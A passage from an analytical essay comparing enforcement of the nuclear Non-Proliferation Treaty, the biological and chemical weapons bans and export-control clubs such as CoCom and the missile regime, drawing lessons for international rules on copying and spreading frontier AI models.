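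Taiwan had been a treaty member since 1970 and admitted inspectors, but it too was working towards a bomb. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, and it later had to accept restrictions on its research reactor, but the work continued quietly. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington then had the reactor shut down for good. The Security Council played no part in either case. Both governments depended on the United States for their defence against a hostile neighbour, so Washington could withhold protection, which mattered far more to them than nuclear technology.

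Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that these cases were part of a wider pattern. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, he began by asking why nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have done so since. From 1976, the US Congress passed laws requiring the president to cut off aid to countries that dealt in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full inspections, unless the president granted a waiver. Miller reasoned that these laws made the threat of sanctions believable, and that a leader with much to lose would consider it before starting a weapons programme.

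Miller tested this with a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured a country's vulnerability by its economic and security dependence on the United States. Once the threat of sanctions was credible, dependent countries were less likely to start a programme. Sanctions against programmes already under way mostly failed. In his later book, Miller counts three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 percent.

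His theory predicts this low success rate. Governments that American sanctions would hurt badly do not start weapons programs, so the United States ends up punishing those that have already decided they can bear it. Enforcement therefore looks weaker than it is, whereas the selection effect in treaties makes compliance look easier than it is. South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions that fit the theory, because both had started before the laws made punishment predictable and then found that it would hurt them more than they had expected.

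The reviewers accepted most of this but raised several difficulties:

- The timing is crowded. The treaty came into force in 1970, and a group of nuclear suppliers began to coordinate their export rules in the middle of the decade, so it is hard to separate the effect of the American laws. Miller answered that supply controls would not explain why no firm US ally has started a programme since the late 1970s while several other countries have.
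- The threat was not consistent. The historian Jayita Sarkar pointed to waivers that let fuel shipments to India continue after its 1974 nuclear test, and to American aid for Pakistan in the 1980s, when Washington needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan got its bomb.
- There is little direct evidence of what went on inside the governments under threat. Julia Macdonald observed that a state may believe a threat and carry on anyway, hoping to hide the work. Miller agreed that more documents from those governments would have improved the book.

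Countries that depend on the United States also tend to have its protection, so they need a bomb less. The comparison before and after 1976 helps with this problem, since American protection was not new in that year, but it does not solve it entirely. Few countries ever started a programme, which also limits the evidence. Still, the basic finding is hard to explain away, and it supports the decentralised form of the enforcement account, since one powerful state threatened to withdraw things that its allies could not do without.

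### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and was a member in good standing for two decades. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear complex at Tuwaitha. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq set up a secret enrichment programme, with some of the work in other buildings of the same complex. The inspectors missed it because their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, at the places where Iraq said it was. Iraq admitted inspectors with much wider powers only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council forced it to. They uncovered the programme within months.

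The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit places that the state has not declared as nuclear sites, often on 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. This repair fits the managerial account, since members found a gap in the rules and closed it by making one another's conduct more visible. It also raises the chance of detection, which is necessary for any threat to work under the enforcement account. But the protocol is voluntary, and although more than 130 states have brought it into force, a government planning to cheat has an obvious reason not to.

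Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating, but enforcement failed. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and first declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. Samples taken by inspectors showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspect sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. The United States negotiated a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

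The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice to withdraw from the treaty. Other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb. It tightened them repeatedly after later tests, but this did not reverse the programme. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

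North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose and a patron on the Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found a similar weakness in arms control generally, where states tend not to call for special inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitors detect an anomaly, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would help with detection, but a permanent Council member could still veto punishment.

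### Iran

An exile opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. As Wasil and colleagues recount, inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the board sent the case to the Security Council. This time the permanent members agreed on several rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the agency's reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for a time, then abandoned them in stages. A threat of punishment deters only if compliance brings relief, so Miller (2019) advised Washington to make relief "prompt and meaningful" after any future bargain.

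The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western permanent member could bring the sanctions back.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on the main enrichment sites. In August Britain, France and Germany used the sanctions clause, and the UN measures came back into effect in late September. The clause worked as its drafters intended, but the measures are weaker because Russia and China refused to recognise them.

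Neither the bombing nor the sanctions brought the inspectors back. Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The IAEA has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Its only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The inspectors have been unable to account for it since.

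At the board meeting of 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented a return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country would reverse cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran had already told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

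Iran's refusal suits a government with something to hide, but its complaint has some basis, since two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that were under inspection. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which no sanction had done. As a result, the outside world also lost its best view of the programme. In terms of the earlier formula, the punishment was very large, but it lowered the chance of detecting the next violation.

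### The 2026 review conference

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, lists what past meetings achieved: an indefinite extension in 1995, 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000, and a 64-point action plan in 2010. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document, as did the one that closed in New York on 22 May 2026.

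*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the conference failed. The American delegation insisted on a sentence in the final draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to the members because he could see there was no consensus. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving future reviews.

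There were problems besides Iran. The drafters had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, which other members see as the nuclear powers' half of the bargain. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

The legal obligations are unchanged, and inspectors can do their work without a conference document. On the enforcement account, the conference's failure therefore matters less than what happens to a state that starts building a bomb. The managerial account gives more reason to worry, because it relies on members being able to question one another and agree on what the rules require. The next review conference is due in 2031.

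### Uranium, chips and weights

The treaty's inspectors could do their work because uranium and plutonium have physical properties that a weights file lacks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out. Advanced AI chips fall somewhere between fissile material and weights in how easily inspectors could track them.

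| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | A weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs an enrichment plant | Needs one of a few advanced factories | Anyone with the file can copy it in hours |
| Counting it | By weight, against declared stocks | By unit, if sellers and buyers keep records | Nobody can know how many copies exist |
| Physical traces | Particles that swabs can pick up | Power use and heat, when many run together | Almost none |
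| After a theft | The owner's stock is short | The owner's stock is short | The owner still has the original |
| Giving it back | A state can ship it abroad under supervision | A buyer can return it | Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone |

The design of the nuclear bomb is somewhat like a model's weights file. Soviet spies took detailed information from the American wartime project, and Hatz notes that Toby Ord, one scholar in her review, concluded from this that even extreme secrecy would not keep a lead for long. But a bomb design is useless without the material, and the Soviet Union still needed years to produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the equivalent of the design and most of the material, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

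This is why proposals for an AI version of the treaty mostly concern chips. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from factory to scrapyard with the accounting of nuclear material.

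Such a registry would be most useful against a country that secretly trains a frontier model, because training takes an enormous number of chips in a few places. It would be much less useful against someone who runs a stolen model on a modest number of chips, and it would not show who holds a copy or what the chips were doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a single cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly check whether a substance is present. Distillation is even harder for an outside inspector to detect, because the copier trains on text it has paid for, and only the model's owner and any reseller have records of the sale.

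The politics of the treaty also differ from those of frontier AI. Andrew Coe, a reviewer of Miller's book, argued that the treaty worked because Washington and Moscow, rivals with large arsenals, colluded to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each feared that if it let its friends have the bomb, the other would do the same, and both would lose influence over their allies. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

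A rule that forbids Chinese companies to copy American models looks more like the 1946 Baruch Plan than the NPT, at least from Beijing's perspective. An agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous models away from third parties would be closer to the NPT. For now, the two governments do not treat the spread of these models as a shared problem in the way the United States and the Soviet Union treated the spread of nuclear weapons, and Chinese developers publish weights that anyone can download.

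## The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN disarmament office, lists 189 members. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the convention has no inspectors, and it also has no court or schedule of penalties, so it is about as close to a pure norm as arms control gets. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly two decades.

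### The rule and the complaint route

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. Whether something counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention sets no permitted amounts and does not list research among the banned activities, so each government largely judges whether its own work is allowed.

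A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations and then, under Article VI, complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. During the negotiations, some states proposed that the permanent members give up their veto over such investigations, but the proposal failed.

Russia is the only member that has ever used Article VI. In October 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine, it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The charge grew out of what Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, describes as a years-long Russian campaign about "biolabs". A meeting of 89 members in Geneva had already failed to agree on it. Russia then asked the Security Council's 15 members to form a commission and report within about four weeks. The United Nations' *Security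 Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records that only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

Mexico, Norway and several other abstainers said that Russia had not produced the evidence. Norway also objected that Russia, the accuser, had drafted the resolution. Ghana argued that only a further assessment by relevant institutions could settle the matter, but the convention has no institution that could make one. India and Brazil called for a binding verification system. Most governments probably judged the accusation correctly, but they had to rely on Russia's documents and the replies of the accused.

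### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s, but by the late 1960s the work was stagnating. Some officials in the Defence Ministry thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and about the same time Moscow decided to expand its own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, attributes the decision mainly to two men.

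Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that party leaders would never pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, wanted to save it. A top-secret decree launched the new effort in 1971, and Moscow signed the convention in April 1972.

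Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. The others worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The older programme had already turned smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons. The new one used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and hardier, for example by making plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. A separate branch worked on diseases of crops and livestock.

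In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts the death toll at 68 or more. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When reports reached the West, American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals. They found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and that the defence minister had visited the city. Washington accused Moscow in 1980, but the meat explanation had some plausibility because anthrax is a disease of livestock. In 1988 Soviet health officials toured the United States to defend that explanation, and some American scientists found them persuasive.

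Outside scientists could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped the victims' homes and workplaces. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The spores had escaped from Compound 19. Moscow continued the programme after the accident, moving production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

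Western governments learned the programme's real size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989, and from a second defector in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and he ordered the offensive work to stop. A Russian delegation returned to the meat story in Geneva in 1997, and officials under Vladimir Putin have described the whole programme as defensive. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in 1992 to visits to one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the Russian military institutes remain closed to outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quotes the book's description of the present situation as "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

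The secret lasted so long partly because the programme had a higher classification than the nuclear one. Zilinskas says this was because the programme was about to become illegal. Even managers at Biopreparat did not know what the General Staff planned to do with the weapons. Offensive and defensive work often went on in the same institutes, and the main test site was on a remote island in the Aral Sea. A plant that makes anthrax for weapons also looks much like one that makes vaccines, and no foreigner had the right to go in and check.

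### Which account fits

Unclear wording, weak capacity and slow implementation cannot explain this violation, because the Soviet leadership knew what it had signed and built an elaborate system to hide the breach. Chayes and Chayes relied on jawboning, the repeated demand for an explanation, but the Soviet Union met such demands with the same false answer for more than a decade.

Distrust did play a part, however, and the managerial account gives it weight. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still secretly developing biological weapons. Soviet officials who visited a former American weapons site in 1972 complained that they had seen too little. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also found that in the late 1960s the US government had run a disinformation campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme, which they called "a horrendous mistake". The KGB's chiefs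 probably knew that the American programme had ended, but Smirnov would have found it harder to make his case if sceptical generals had been able to see this for themselves.

The enforcement account fits better. The chance of detection was low, and partial detection in 1979 brought accusations but no penalty severe enough to stop the work. However, that account assumes a state that weighs gains against losses, and Zilinskas describes a messier process. The programme served a scientist's budget and a general's directorate, while much of the military establishment cared far more about nuclear weapons. A threat against the Soviet Union as a whole might have done little to deter the people who benefited from the programme.

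### Attempts to add verification

In the mid-1990s members began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The 2001 draft would have required annual declarations of biodefence sites, visits to sites chosen at random, and investigations by an independent body. The United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern for proprietary information. American officials also argued that the system would not catch a determined cheat. This was a reasonable objection, since staff can sterilise a fermentation tank before visitors arrive, and a clean report would then help the violator. But under such a system the Soviet Union would have had to declare or conceal some fifty sites every year, while inspectors could ask about any of them.

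Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group, which operates by consensus, to strengthen the convention. As of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. Five negotiating days remain, from 7 to 11 December, before the report goes to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as one of the deepest remaining disputes. Some members want easier access to biological technology, and others want to keep their right to refuse sales.

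Even if every member agreed to the draft, it would not provide for inspectors. The draft would set up a scientific advisory body and a system for helping poorer members, but on verification it would only start another working group. Delegates still disagree about whether the result could be legally binding. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

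American policy is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) described this as an apparent reversal after more than two decades of opposition. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the opportunity rather than pick apart the proposal. But in August 2026 the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally binding".

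### Why so few states have biological weapons

No government today admits to having biological weapons. The best-documented programmes since 1975 are those of the Soviet Union, Iraq (which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it) and, on a smaller scale, apartheid South Africa. The US State Department has judged in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and it has raised concerns about China and Iran. These are few countries compared with the many that could master the technology, and CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit.

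One explanation is a taboo against biological weapons. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind, and his colleagues in the Kremlin regarded the remark as a gross indiscretion. After 1972 the Soviet government could have left the convention on grounds of supreme national interest, but it chose to stay and lie about its weapons. In its 2022 complaint, Russia tried to use the taboo against an enemy. These cases show that governments are ashamed to be seen with biological weapons, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from making them.

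Armies may also not have wanted biological weapons much. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Zilinskas writes that sceptical Soviet officers may have been encouraged by the American decision, which rested partly on doubts about the weapons' military usefulness. Soviet scientists thought their weapons were meant mostly for the aftermath of a nuclear war or for a war with China. If most armies felt the same way, the convention required most of its members to give up little they wanted, and their compliance is weak evidence that the norm is strong. Chemical weapons provide a rough check, since they also carry a strong taboo but are easier to use on a battlefield, and governments have used them far more often.

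Other states may be cheating undetected. The Soviet programme stayed secret with some fifty sites, and one with only a site or two could be easier to hide. Hidden programmes are hard to find even with inspections. UN inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq did not admit to having an offensive germ programme until 1995. The large programmes were eventually exposed by defectors, inspections or a change of government, so another on the Soviet scale is unlikely, but small ones are quite possible.

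States have probably held back mainly because biological weapons have little military value. The taboo also helps by making an open programme embarrassing. Both would restrain states less reliably if biotechnology made the weapons more useful, as Ovchinnikov promised it would.

### What inspectors added for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of inspectors at about 100. The inspectors visit declared plants and check the destruction of stockpiles. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. The accused member cannot refuse, and the organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded one. An accuser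 may have to reveal its intelligence sources or quarrel with the suspect's patron, and it risks clearing a government that has hidden the evidence well.

Syria tested the ban on chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed or destroyed. But the government had not given up everything. Chlorine attacks followed, and in 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

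The convention's members then found a way around the Security Council. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021, after it had done so, they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild punishment for gassing civilians. Individual governments went further, imposing sanctions and, in 2017 and 2018, launching missile strikes. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW still had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

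By 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, some 72,000 tonnes. In Syria they established facts that were difficult to dismiss as American propaganda. The biological convention cannot match either achievement. But the inspectors could not find everything that a government was determined to hide, and they had no power to make it stop. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, under inspection, only six months before the 2018 nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Punishment did not always depend on the inspectors, either. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the attack before the OPCW had reported on the poison.

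### Hidden work on AI models

Copying a frontier model is at least as easy to hide as running a germ weapons laboratory. It doesn't require the fifty institutes or the island test site that the Soviet germ weapons program used. Distillation, like growing anthrax, also looks much the same to an inspector whether or not it breaks a rule.

A pledge alone against copying would therefore lead to accusations that nobody could settle. In the distillation dispute, the Kenyan or Brazilian government has no neutral body to ask whether the American evidence is sound. An independent laboratory with access to account records and both models could give them an answer, much as the OPCW did on Syria, even without the power to punish anyone. But the accused company would have to grant it access, and the accusing company would have to hand over customer data and trade secrets. Similar worries about business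 secrets helped to defeat the biological protocol in 2001.

The good record of the biological weapons ban is also a poor guide to how a pledge on AI would fare. Most armies gave up little when they renounced plague and anthrax, but companies that are behind in AI would lose a great deal under a ban on copying models, and their governments might also see a military advantage in the copies.

Secrecy may be harder to keep in AI, however. Insiders had to defect to expose the Soviet programme, whereas AI engineers change employers often, so word of a company's copying may get out. But if a government steals weights for its own use, the people who know are likely to be intelligence officers.

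## Export-control clubs: CoCom, the missile regime and Wassenaar

Export-control clubs are informal groups of supplier states that agree not to sell a technology to a rival, because they want to keep it from that rival and do not trust its promises. The rival is not a party to the agreement, so the members' own companies are the ones tempted to cheat. The clubs have no courts, inspectors or penalties of their own, and their members have often relied on the United States to punish cheating.

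### Lists and licences

The members of a club agree on a detailed technical list of goods, and each government copies it into its own regulations. A company that wants to sell a listed machine abroad applies to its own ministry for a licence, stating who the buyer is and what the machine is for, and national officials grant or refuse it. National customs officers and prosecutors deal with companies that lie or ship without a licence. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that members agree by consensus on the lists and guidelines, which are politically but not legally binding.

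Each member of an export-control club would prefer the others to refuse a sale while its own companies make it. The sales can be large because many of the goods are dual-use, meaning civilian products with military applications. A member that refuses alone loses the business, and the buyer gets the goods anyway. Most clubs therefore ask a member that refuses a sale to tell the others, who promise to consult it before approving the same sale.

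| Club | Years | What it covers | What members promise about a sensitive sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Arms, nuclear goods and dual-use technology for communist countries | To get every other member's consent |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | To sell mostly to states that accept full international inspection |
| Australia Group | Since 1985 | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | To consult before approving what another member refused |
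| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | To presume refusal for the largest systems |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | To decide alone and report some decisions to the others |

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: most of the NATO countries, Japan and, later, Australia. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders ever put their agreement in writing. Some governments would have had trouble defending the embargo in their parliaments, so members kept the proceedings secret.

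Each week delegates considered requests to sell items on the embargo list, and a single objection was enough to block a sale. They turned down only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although American exporters made about two-fifths of all the requests. The embargo could still have deterred sales despite the low refusal rate, because companies had little reason to apply for a sale they knew was hopeless.

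Governments could also allow sales without seeking CoCom's approval. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), the American company Cyril Bath applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government at first refused, then relented because a French competitor was already selling similar ones. But France had never sought approval and did not admit to the sales, so CoCom turned Cyril Bath down. A French official later told the Office of Technology Assessment, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter."

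Early on, Washington's main leverage over the other members was aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion. A 1951 law known as the Battle Act told the president to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. No president ever did so, partly because an approved exception gave him a formal reason not to. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid. The threat of losing aid had largely gone by the 1970s, but West German, French and Japanese officials still mostly thought CoCom useful. The Germans and French also said that companies watched their foreign competitors closely for commercial reasons, which gave CoCom free informants.

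### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

A spy ring led by John Walker, an American navy man, told Soviet intelligence that the United States could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. To make quieter propellers, the Soviet Union needed milling machines that could cut along many axes at once. CoCom banned selling the Eastern bloc any machine with three or more independently moving axes.

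In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8 percent owned by the Toshiba Corporation, agreed to supply the Soviet Union with four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each could shape propellers nine metres across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers and software that guided them. The companies told their governments that the goods were for simpler, two-axis equipment at a civilian site in Leningrad. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines. It had turned down Soviet requests before, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

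Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that arranged the deal, demanded money to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they uncovered the sale from a series of clues, one of which, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. No licensing office caught the sale in either account, and the public learned of it only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

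Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, and police arrested two of its employees. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and prosecuted its manager. Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The US government suspended Toshiba's blanket licence to buy American goods, so officials had to approve sensitive purchases one by one, Tech Monitor reported.

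Senator Jake Garn proposed banning all imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that allies might retaliate or lose interest in CoCom, and American companies that depended on Toshiba components lobbied hard against the ban. Reagan's *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) imposed narrower sanctions. For three years, with some exceptions, federal agencies could not buy from the parent companies or the guilty subsidiaries. Only the subsidiaries were barred from selling in the United States during that time, so Toshiba could still sell televisions to Americans. For future cases, the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* section required the president to punish any foreign company whose breach of CoCom rules substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc in submarine warfare and certain other military fields.

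### How much American pressure explains

Formally, Japan and Norway punished their own companies under their own laws. Wrubel thought this was right, since American export law did not cover Japanese goods sold by a Japanese company. But both governments investigated only after Washington complained, and Japan offered to raise the number of its inspectors from 34 to 80 while Congress was debating sanctions. Wrubel puts Toshiba's annual sales in the United States at about $2.3 billion, some eighty times what the eight machines had earned. Threatening sales that large is the kind of punishment Downs recommended.

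The managerial account also explains part of the episode. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, and nobody in the Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine's paperwork. More staff and better checks were sensible remedies, and Japan adopted them when it had a reason to act quickly.

American pressure had limits, though. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by claiming authority over foreign goods that contained American technology. Lind and Mastanduno recount that European governments told their firms to honour the contracts. Margaret Thatcher, Washington's closest ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and Reagan lifted the measures within a year. The allies agreed with the United States about machines for submarines far more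 than about gas pipes. The 1988 order named no French company, so France also escaped penalties, although its machine-tool sales had helped to change Toshiba Machine's mind.

Such claims over foreign goods also give buyers a reason to avoid American parts. According to Lind and Mastanduno, controls on satellites reduced American firms' share of the world market from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005.

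It is hard to establish whether CoCom held the Soviet military back. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, thought it "probably" did. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics accounted for a lead of two to five years. But the Defense Department later calculated that Soviet spying and buying had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy itself did much to limit what the country gained from Western technology. Soviet factories had production quotas to meet and little reason to experiment, so they struggled to use what spies brought home, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced.

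### The missile regime

In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Members promise a "strong presumption" of refusing to export complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they judge exports of smaller systems and most components case by case. The regime now has 35 members.

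The Condor II missile was an early test of the missile regime. Argentina began developing it in the early 1980s with Egypt as a partner and Iraqi funding. It was designed to have a range of about 1,000 kilometres, and European companies, many of them German, provided much of the expertise. The regime's controls slowed the project by making parts harder to get. In 1988 American agents arrested a rocket engineer in California who was trying to ship missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt pulled out soon afterwards. Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, scrapped the project over his air force's objections because he valued better relations with Washington and access to Western technology more than the missile. Argentina joined the regime in 1993. The case resembles those of South Korea and Taiwan.

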